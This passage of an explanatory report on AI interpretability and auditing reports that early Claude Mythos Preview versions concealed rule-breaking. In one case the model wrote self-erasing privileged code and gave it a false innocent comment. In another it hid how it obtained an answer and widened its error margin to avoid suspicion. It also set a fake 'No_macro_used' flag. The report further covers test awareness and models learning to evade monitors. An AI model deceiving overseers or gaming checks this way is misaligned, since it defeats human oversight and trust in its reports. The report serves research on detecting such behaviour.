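These rates are low, and the model had been instructed to hide, but they suggest that the reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, is harder to monitor. Anthropic still describes Mythos Preview's reasoning as generally legible and a good guide to the model's actions, but says a training incident may have changed how the model uses its reasoning.

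Some reasoning that a model doesn't write down may be readable in its activations. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, these concepts carry multi-step reasoning, such as going from Dallas to Texas to the state capital, Austin, and can reveal thinking that doesn't appear in the model's output. If so, a developer could use the lens to watch for a hidden plan. The lens doesn't cover automatic processing, which might include aims that work more like habits, such as paying familiar suppliers.

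### Covering tracks

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected partners only, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before the release, Anthropic's staff used early versions for programming. In rare cases, these versions broke a rule and then hid it. Monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none with the final version. The system card examines two of these cases with a sparse autoencoder and a verbalizer.

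In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for the erasure, that it would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when it wrote the line that set off the exploit. The verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

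In the other session, the model was supposed to estimate a number without reading the database records that contained it. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer by accident. The model submitted that answer without saying where it came from and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

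In the session with the margin of error, the model wrote openly that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read its reasoning would have recognised the deception. In the session with the self-erasing code, the features contradict the only reason the model gave, so they are more useful there, but misreading them would also do more harm.

Sometimes the model wrote nothing about its reasons. During training, it had to complete a task without macros, which are small scripts inside a document. It used them anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True", which had no function. The verbalizer described this line as a signal to possible checkers, although the model had not mentioned any. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers training a later model, Claude Opus 4.8,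 found cases in which it appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output had mentioned.

These tools helped more to explain the worst incidents than to prevent them. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before staff could use it widely as an agent, but the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered through monitoring of actual use. Watching features during training revealed some milder cases, such as the model searching a computer for files about how its task was scored.

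### How often Claude recognises a test

Anthropic has also used verbalizers to measure whether a model is aware of being tested when it doesn't say so. The verbalizer produces a written explanation of the activation at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its next reply. Another model then judges whether the explanation mentions a test.

| What the researchers examined | Share with signs of awareness |
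|---|---|
| Claude in a test of destructive coding | 16% |
| Claude on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Claude in ordinary conversations with users | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview in behavioural tests, by turn | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview in behavioural tests, by conversation | About 29% |
| Mythos Preview in real coding sessions, by turn | About 0.3% |

The 7.6% includes some turns in which the model mentioned the test openly, though in most it did not. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. The best-known figure, from the system card's summary, is that about 29% of "transcripts" showed unspoken awareness of being tested. In the detailed results, that figure is for separate conversations within a transcript, 71.3% of which showed no such awareness. Most full transcripts contained some, but counting them this way overstates the problem because some investigations end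 with a debriefing that discusses testing openly.

Nobody can check these figures directly, because no independent record exists of how a model interprets its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measure varied as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool responds to something about tests.

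A verbalizer might get its description from clues in the text, though. In one scenario, a user of a darknet market asked Mythos Preview to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the dialogue as constructed. Most human readers would have suspected a test too. The verbalizer is a language model, so it might have recovered the gist of the conversation from the activation and concluded on its own that the dialogue was constructed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this kind of problem "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to such tools.

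The same paper tested models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. Explanations named the word, which did not appear in the text, at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. This counts against the objection, but a clever reader could have guessed some of the words from the hints. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also trained a separate probe for evaluation awareness, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

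The comparison with real use also has a weakness, because the tests are full of threats, secrets and suicidal customers, which are rare in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in real high-stakes situations. A fairer comparison would use real conversations as dramatic as the tests, but few exist.

### Suppressing awareness

A model might recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, so even a perfect measure of its awareness would not show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. To find out, Anthropic suppresses the awareness by steering and checks whether the behaviour changes. It described this procedure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated it on an early version of Mythos Preview.

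The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In one prompt of a pair an agent recognises that it is in a test, and in the other it does not. They subtract the activations for the second kind from those for the first, which leaves a direction v that stands for test awareness. While the model works through the behavioural tests, they replace each activation h with

h − 0.1v

having first scaled v so that its length in the middle of the network matches that of a typical activation. Much stronger steering would have made the output degenerate. They made two more directions in the same way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. As a control, they also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

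Suppressing Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest change was a greater willingness to help people with harmful requests. Deception increased slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic says the results are in line with those for earlier models.

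For a developer, this is moderately good news. The ordinary test scores were somewhat too favourable, but the model was not very different from what they suggested. However, the experiment can't show that awareness of being tested was what had restrained the model. Inside the model, the suspicion that a conversation is a test may overlap with the suspicion that a user has bad intentions, and weakening both would also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Steering at this strength may also leave some of the awareness in place, in which case the true effect would be larger.

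Models could also learn about tests from published descriptions of them. The research digest reports a study in which training on descriptions of monitors or evaluation designs led models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. If that holds for commercial models, detailed public descriptions of safety tests will gradually make those tests less informative.

### From an active feature to an intention

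Anthropic concludes from the active features that early versions of Mythos Preview were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their text left this unclear. An active concealment feature shows that the model meant to conceal something only if the feature is labeled correctly, concerns the model's own action, and helped cause that action.

A feature's label is a guess based on example passages, and it can be wrong in a new setting, as when the "vehicle maintenance" feature responded to heart valves. A "concealment" label is harder to check than one about car parts, because text about hiding things includes crime novels, security manuals and instructions for surprise parties.

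A correctly labelled feature may be active only because the model is reading or writing about a subject. When Anthropic searches training transcripts, it flags any in which a chosen feature is more active than in 99% of a comparison set, so about one ordinary transcript in a hundred gets a flag. If concealment were as rare in training as in coding sessions, a million transcripts would produce about 10,000 flags and at most one real case. The researchers therefore discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction, and review the most worrying ones by hand.

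The two cover-ups did not come from a blind search of this kind. In the database session, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that was too broad. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only once the answer appeared. That pattern fits an accident followed by a recognised breach of the rules much better than a feature that responds to databases in general.

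However, a model can recognise a breach without intending one. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out but added a place where the user could insert it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it did this, while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic takes the features to mean that the model represented getting around a check, but not that it regarded this as wrong. In a training task, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied some files instead. A feature for guilt was active when it did this, although the solution was valid.

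Steering experiments on such features gave surprising results. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening this feature usually made the model stop and refuse, calling the task unsafe, whereas it should have made the search more likely if the feature drove it. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, because the model tried ordinary methods and never considered the risky one. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the act and its wrongness, so it brings the act to mind when weakly active but prevents it when strongly active.

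In other experiments of this kind, when the researchers strengthened patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Strengthening patterns for frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Some of the damage may therefore result from too little deliberation rather than a hidden harmful goal, and the two problems need different remedies.

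Anthropic reports no steering experiments on the two cover-ups, and says it did not test whether unspoken thoughts about a grader affected the model's actions in training. In one of those training cases, where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer and suspects the autoencoder was too small. That may well be right, but a developer that finds a reason to dismiss every negative result would report hidden thoughts even if there were none.

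Researchers could test for a motive to conceal by changing one part of the situation, as Aditya and Gerson did for other motives. They could rerun the session with the self-erasing code and tell the model that nobody would compare the files, or that a separate log had already recorded the change. If the model erased the code only when doing so would hide something, concealment would be a much better explanation than tidiness.

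Activations may be a poor substitute for rerunning a model under changed conditions. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. Another model then tried to work this out from the verbalizer's explanation alone. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the verbalizer's training, and better designs did not help. The researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and claims about a model's motive depend on that information.

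The features therefore support the claim that early versions of Mythos Preview represented what they were doing as hiding something. This makes an innocent mistake less likely and helps developers identify which sessions to rerun. It remains unclear whether the hiding was an aim or a by-product of finishing the task, though Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no separate goal.

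### Judging one's own model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. The company also trained the autoencoders, chose which sessions to publish and decided what they meant. It published several embarrassing episodes that outsiders could not have discovered, but it had a commercial interest in the overall verdict. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and describes the company's interpretability work on recent models as "limited". The public version omits some passages, which an internal team can read. Anthropic promised to show them to some external reviewers too, and to ask whether the omissions were appropriate.

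The readings are more credible because the company took the precaution of never using the activity of features directly as a training signal. Training therefore did not directly reward the model for keeping its activations free of suspicious patterns. But the company sometimes corrected training problems that the features had revealed, which, as with Amodei's hidden exam, makes the evidence slightly less independent.

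Other people have begun to examine models they did not build. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how each company ran its own tests for misalignment on the other's public models in 2025, using simulated situations to see how the models behaved. Anthropic has also released its code, along with trained verbalizers for several open models, so outsiders can now test how often the verbalizers' explanations are wrong. They can't yet use these tools to check what Anthropic reports about Claude, because they would need Claude's activations.

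## How well do the tools work, and are simpler ones as good?

Researchers can test interpretability tools on tasks with known answers, even without access to Claude. Some studies compare methods that use a model's internal activations with methods that only read its text. Others compare elaborate ways of using activations, such as sparse autoencoders, with simple ones, such as probes. A poor result for sparse autoencoders doesn't show that companies should ignore activations, since probes use them too.

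### Probes against text monitors

A company may want to know when users of its chatbot are discussing something that could end badly, such as a medical emergency or a risky investment. It can have a second language model read every conversation, or it can fit a probe to the chatbot's own activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on activations from one of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, using high-stakes and low-stakes conversations written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other collections, including medical notes, mental health discussions and records of agents using tools.

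The probes ranked these conversations about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes use activations that the chatbot has already computed, whereas a text monitor has to process the whole conversation again.

The largest text monitors were more accurate than the probes. When each method gave false alarms on 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. However, a company can improve its probe with a few labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. Just 32 made the probe noticeably better, and with more it outperformed the best monitor that relied on instructions alone.

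Probes have a clearer advantage in detecting made-up statements. In 2025 Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. With Llama 3.3 70B, their probe had an AUC of 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning and takes more computation, scored 0.71. An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so the text gives a reader little evidence that it is invented. The model's activations may contain more evidence, since other researchers have found features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't.

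By 2026 companies were using probes in their products. Google DeepMind reported in January that it had deployed them to detect misuse of Gemini. It had first had to redesign them, because probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Anthropic described a defence against jailbreaks that combines probes with larger classifiers. These are the companies' own accounts, but they show that at least one method for reading a model's internals is useful enough, and takes little enough computing power, to run on real traffic.

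### What happens when the target is rare

Half the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' tests were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. Real traffic is seldom so balanced. If a share π of conversations is high-stakes, and a probe detects a share d of those while giving false alarms on a share f of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

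For the best probe, d is 0.43 and f is 0.01. The table shows what this means for a million conversations.

| High-stakes conversations | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |

The probe is the same in every row. In a medical chatbot, where high-stakes conversations are common, most of its alarms would be real. In a general assistant, where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the probe would raise 24 alarms for every real case it caught. At three minutes per alarm, staff would need about 520 hours to review the alarms from a million conversations, and the probe would miss 570 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones. The best text monitor would do only slightly better, with about 5% of its alarms real.

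A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the best text monitor examines only the 10,420 conversations the probe has flagged, and the two make their mistakes independently. About 237 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 70% would be real. But the pair would miss more than three-quarters of the high-stakes conversations, because both have to flag a case. The operator can lower the probe's threshold to catch more. But if that means accepting false alarms on 20% to 40% of ordinary conversations, the second monitor must read at least that share of the traffic, and most of the savings disappear.

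McKenzie and colleagues tested a combination of this kind, and it beat either method alone for the same budget. This held even when the second monitor was a small model that did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But they passed on the conversations whose scores were closest to the median. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations, where the probe is least certain. If only one in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the rule would send the wrong cases to the second monitor. An operator would have to pass on the highest-scoring conversations instead, and test the combination again on realistic traffic.

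### Why sparse autoencoders lost to probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up accidental patterns in them. If the harmful requests in its training data happened to end in a bracket more often than the harmless ones, it might learn to detect brackets. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to avoid this problem. If their features matched the concepts a model uses, a detector built from only a few features would have fewer accidental patterns to pick up and should work better on unfamiliar requests.

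Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in a March 2025 report. Their detectors had to recognise harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B model, even when a jailbreak disguised them, but ignore harmful text when the user only wanted something innocent, such as a word count. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

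An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fit the training examples and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment helps explain the result. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, it also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder must have discarded information that the probe could use. That information may be a single concept of harmful intent that the model has but the autoencoder failed to learn. Or the model may have no such concept, and the linear probe may succeed by adding up many weak clues.

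Smith and colleagues admit that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Its features had revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, including the brackets, and the researchers removed these before training the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such differences about as well. They also found no consistent benefit from autoencoders when they made the probing tasks harder. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that newer autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately without a matching improvement on useful tasks.

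These two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both. But the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, so it had good reason to hope for a better result. The Barclays researchers, who had no connection with this work, also got higher accuracy from probes trained directly on activations.

Autoencoders remain useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in the hospital study of race. Once researchers know what they want to detect, collecting examples and training a probe usually works better. Smith and colleagues largely agreed, and their team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

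### Steering with words

The simplest alternative to steering a model is to tell it what to do. An operator who wants a chatbot to mention a bridge can strengthen a feature for bridges or write "mention a bridge" in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods. A language model writes its examples by answering instructions normally, and then by working in a given concept without using the words that define it. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on the benchmark, and Orgad and colleagues summarise the results as showing that prompting and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) often outperform interpretability methods.

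*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. The choice of feature therefore matters a great deal. But the main attraction of an autoencoder was that it finds concepts without labelled examples. An engineer who needs such examples anyway can use them to fine-tune the model and get a result at least as good. More encouragingly for interpretability, the features they chose tended to cause the behaviour their labels described, even without the supervised part of the method.

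Steering is most valuable when telling the model something would defeat the purpose. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested could make it suspect that it is. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. After researchers used steering to weaken the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda's team considers this one of the best practical results in interpretability. They also note that autoencoder features did no better than simple directions calculated from pairs of prompts, so the result supports using a model's internals but not using complicated tools to do so.

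### Can anyone understand the whole model?

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems such as language models cannot be reduced to mechanisms that a person can read. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside the networks, though they might find interesting clues. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, he hoped instead to divide the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people could interpret.

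Models are hard to understand partly because they are so large. Amodei suspects that even small ones contain a billion concepts. At ten seconds per label, a person reading nonstop would need 317 years to get through a billion labels, and she still wouldn't know how the concepts interact. A summary short enough for a person to read has to leave most of this out, perhaps including the exception that matters.

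A system with too many parts to follow can still obey simple laws. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay, compares language models to steam engines, which people used long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Studying the engines led to thermodynamics, which doesn't need to track individual molecules. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because thermodynamics predicts averages over vast numbers of molecules, such as pressure and temperature, and one odd molecule makes no difference to them. A safety engineer worries about the one request in a million where a model does something terrible, and a law about average behaviour might not cover that.

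Nanda once believed that interpretability was the most realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, but he has since changed his mind. He accepts the usual objection to testing, that a deceptive model could behave well for its testers, but thinks people who raise it often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't prove that a model has none. He doubts that either approach will make people highly confident about systems much more intelligent than themselves.

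Nanda therefore wants companies to use a model's internals as one layer of protection among several. Other layers could include reading the chain of thought, comparing answers from many copies of the model that can't coordinate, and setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave. Extra layers, like extra models in a vote, help much less if they all fail on the same cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and text monitors tend to make different mistakes, which supports Nanda's case, although they weren't looking for a model that was trying to hide.

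Some defenders of complete understanding propose that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything dangerous in it. This would work only if they had really understood the 99.9%. An autoencoder's features can have reasonable labels while their exact strengths carry information that the labels don't cover, so the reduced model might still contain what the researchers meant to remove. Nanda also worries that many individually harmless parts could be dangerous in combination.

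His own team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now works on problems where it can measure success, such as detecting harmful requests. The team regrets judging its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations, which taught it little because nobody knew how accurate a useful tool had to be.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still defends the more ambitious goal. One argument for it is that practical tasks encourage researchers to make small improvements to existing methods. Major discoveries often come from people who could not have said in advance what their work was for, and a team that had to show results every few weeks might never make one. Nanda's team concedes that this may be true and thinks some researchers should continue the ambitious work, but thinks too many already do it because it is more enjoyable.

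Orgad and colleagues suggest a test that both camps could accept. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They also ask how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have shown that it works. The bracket discovery passes because it led the Google DeepMind team to clean its data, but a circuit diagram that leads nobody to act differently would fail. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough.

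The test can miss discoveries that become useful only years later. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and say exploratory work remains essential. They object mainly to the lack of an agreed standard for success. Researchers in other branches of machine learning must show improvement on established benchmarks, but an interpretability researcher can publish a new method without showing that it is useful.

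### Cammarata's neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay that revived hopes of fully understanding AI models. He had helped to establish the view that a typical neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things, and he now thinks he and others misread the evidence. One much-discussed neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it.

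He calls the underlying process recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another example, a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to some coded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

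In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Chance alone would rarely shift a figure from a sample that size by more than four percentage points. Each neuron has two poles, because it can respond in a positive or a negative direction. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

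The rise from 1.7% to 70% exaggerates the progress, because the two figures measure different things. *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the 2023 figure of 1.7% to 5,203 neurons whose written explanations accounted for at least half the variation in their activity. The 70% figure depends on a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron that responds strongly to "do it yourself" and weakly to thousands of other phrases has an obvious main meaning. But if the weak responses make up most of the variation, an explanation that mentions only "do it yourself" would fail the 2023 test. Cammarata also had much better AI tools the second time.

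Neurons with one main meaning don't rule out superposition. In the earlier example, two neurons hold three concepts, 120 degrees apart. If the first concept points straight up, the vertical neuron's positive pole responds only to that concept, and the horizontal neuron's two poles each respond to one of the others. Only the vertical neuron's negative pole responds to two concepts. An auditor would find that three of the four poles had a single meaning, although the network holds more concepts than it has neurons.

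IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as one meaning, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that knowing what individual neurons do would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks, active together, might help to represent a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody could check them all by hand, let alone larger groups.

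Cammarata thinks networks become easier to understand as researchers understand more of them, much as each solved crossword clue helps with the next. He also expects bigger models to be easier to understand, because their neurons respond to more specific things. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it directly for something as vague as "deception", which probably consists of many smaller parts. He presents this as a hypothesis and calls the language-model results preliminary until a technical paper appears.

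An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, but an observer quoted by thezvi noticed that interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much calmer about it. If even Gao, who defends complete reverse engineering, reacted this calmly, outsiders have good reason to wait for the paper. Goodfire has an interest in the answer because it sells interpretability, but others can easily test the central claim. They can take a fresh sample of neurons, write down one meaning for each, and see how well people who know only that meaning can predict when the neuron responds.

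### Where the 2027 target stands

Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of autumn 2026, nobody had shown that it could. Anthropic's auditing agent, given a verbalizer but no training data, found the planted motive in at most 15% of attempts. Auditors of the altered Llama models succeeded more than half the time (58%), but with a tool that didn't use the models' internals. Anthropic's review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

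Other assessments are similar. *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 guide for general readers, says that after maps of features generally failed to beat simpler methods, researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would explain everything. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about Cammarata's work but calls mechanistic interpretability "very far from being solved". It also quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah as saying that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

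The target could still become realistic quickly. Verbalizers raised the success rate in the planted-motive test severalfold within a single project. Cammarata relied on AI tools that did not exist in 2023. Despite his doubts, Nanda says he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of very capable AI systems worked on interpretability.

It would also be hard to know when anyone had met the target of detecting most problems, because nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has. Researchers can count the problems they plant in a model, but these may be easier to find than natural ones. A company could make a rough estimate the way ecologists estimate a fish population, by sampling twice and seeing how many fish turn up both times. Suppose interpretability finds 20 problems, ordinary testing finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Testing found half of the problems that interpretability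 found. If it also found half of all problems, there are 30 in total, and the company has found 25 of them. But some problems are easier for both methods to find, which makes the real total higher than the estimate. Problems that both methods are bad at finding would hardly affect the estimate.

### False assurance

A weak tool can make people less safe if they trust it too much. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim. It audits the model with a tool that finds such aims 15% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The audit finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is now

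0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

The audit has barely changed the risk. If the company wrongly believes the tool finds hidden aims 90% of the time, it will calculate a risk of 1.1%, which is almost eight times too low. It might then drop other precautions, such as limits on what the model can do without approval, and end up worse off than if it had skipped the audit.

Interpretability results are easy to believe because a readable label looks like an explanation even when it is wrong, as with a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance" that responded to heart valves. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and compared the results with those from trained networks. Some features of the trained networks clearly reflected something learned, but the usual summary scores often did not distinguish real learning from an artefact.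 A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

Companies can test a tool before they trust it. They can plant a problem in a model without telling the auditors, count how often the tool finds it, and publish the failures along with the successes. They should also try the tool on a network with random weights or with no planted problem, to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. If the tool finds the planted problem only 15% of the time, that is disappointing but useful to know, because it means a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no problems.

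### Could better understanding speed up AI?

Some people in AI safety worry that interpretability will succeed and developers will use it to build more powerful models faster. Orgad and colleagues present something similar as an advantage. Developers now improve their designs largely by trial and error. If they knew how each choice of data or architecture affects a model's behaviour, they could try fewer designs and use less labour and computing power. In one robotics project, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance. They discarded the harmful ones and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the original data.

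Work that improves a model's performance is difficult to separate from safety work. A probe that detects invented citations makes a chatbot less likely to mislead a patient, but it also makes the chatbot more useful and easier to sell. A method that finds harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data could also find the training examples that taught a model to deceive. Companies have a stronger financial reason to pay for better performance than for evidence that might delay a release.

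So far, the tools' weakness limits both their danger and their benefit. If prompting and fine-tuning usually steer a model better than adjusting its features does, a developer who wants a more capable model will mostly use prompting and fine-tuning. The danger becomes more serious if Cammarata is right that researchers will soon be able to understand most of a network. A company that understood its model that well could use the same method to remove a dangerous mechanism or to copy a useful one into a larger model, and it could choose to do either first.

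## What can regulators and auditors check from outside?

When a developer reports that it looked inside a model and found nothing dangerous, a regulator has to decide how far to trust the company's judgment of its own product. An independent auditor could repeat the work, but only with the access the developer gives her, which is often limited to sending the model questions.

### What each kind of access can show

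*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documents and results of the company's own tests.

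The table applies this to the agent that learned to pay familiar suppliers instead of checking what the company had ordered.

| The auditor has | What she can do | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send a genuine invoice from a new supplier | The agent refuses it |
| Activations | Fit a probe for "familiar supplier" | The agent registers familiarity, but may not use it |
| Weights | Suppress that pattern and rerun the invoice | Familiarity affects the decision |
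| Training records | Sort the training invoices by supplier | Every genuine invoice came from a familiar firm |

Sorting the invoices is the easiest of these checks and takes no knowledge of neural networks. It can't show which of the two aims the agent learned, but the auditor can use the results to decide which invoice to send next. When teams looked for the motive Anthropic's researchers had planted in Claude, the proof also came from the training documents.

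*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true if the auditor queries the same system that customers use and the system doesn't behave differently under test.

But an auditor who can only query a product can't examine its parts separately. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The auditor can't tell which, but if a filter blocked the answer, somebody who stole the model could run it without the filter and get the explanation. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

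An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently. She can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use it to choose the next change instead of guessing. People developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see which abilities its safety training hid but did not remove. A thief who stole the weights, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could recover the same abilities.

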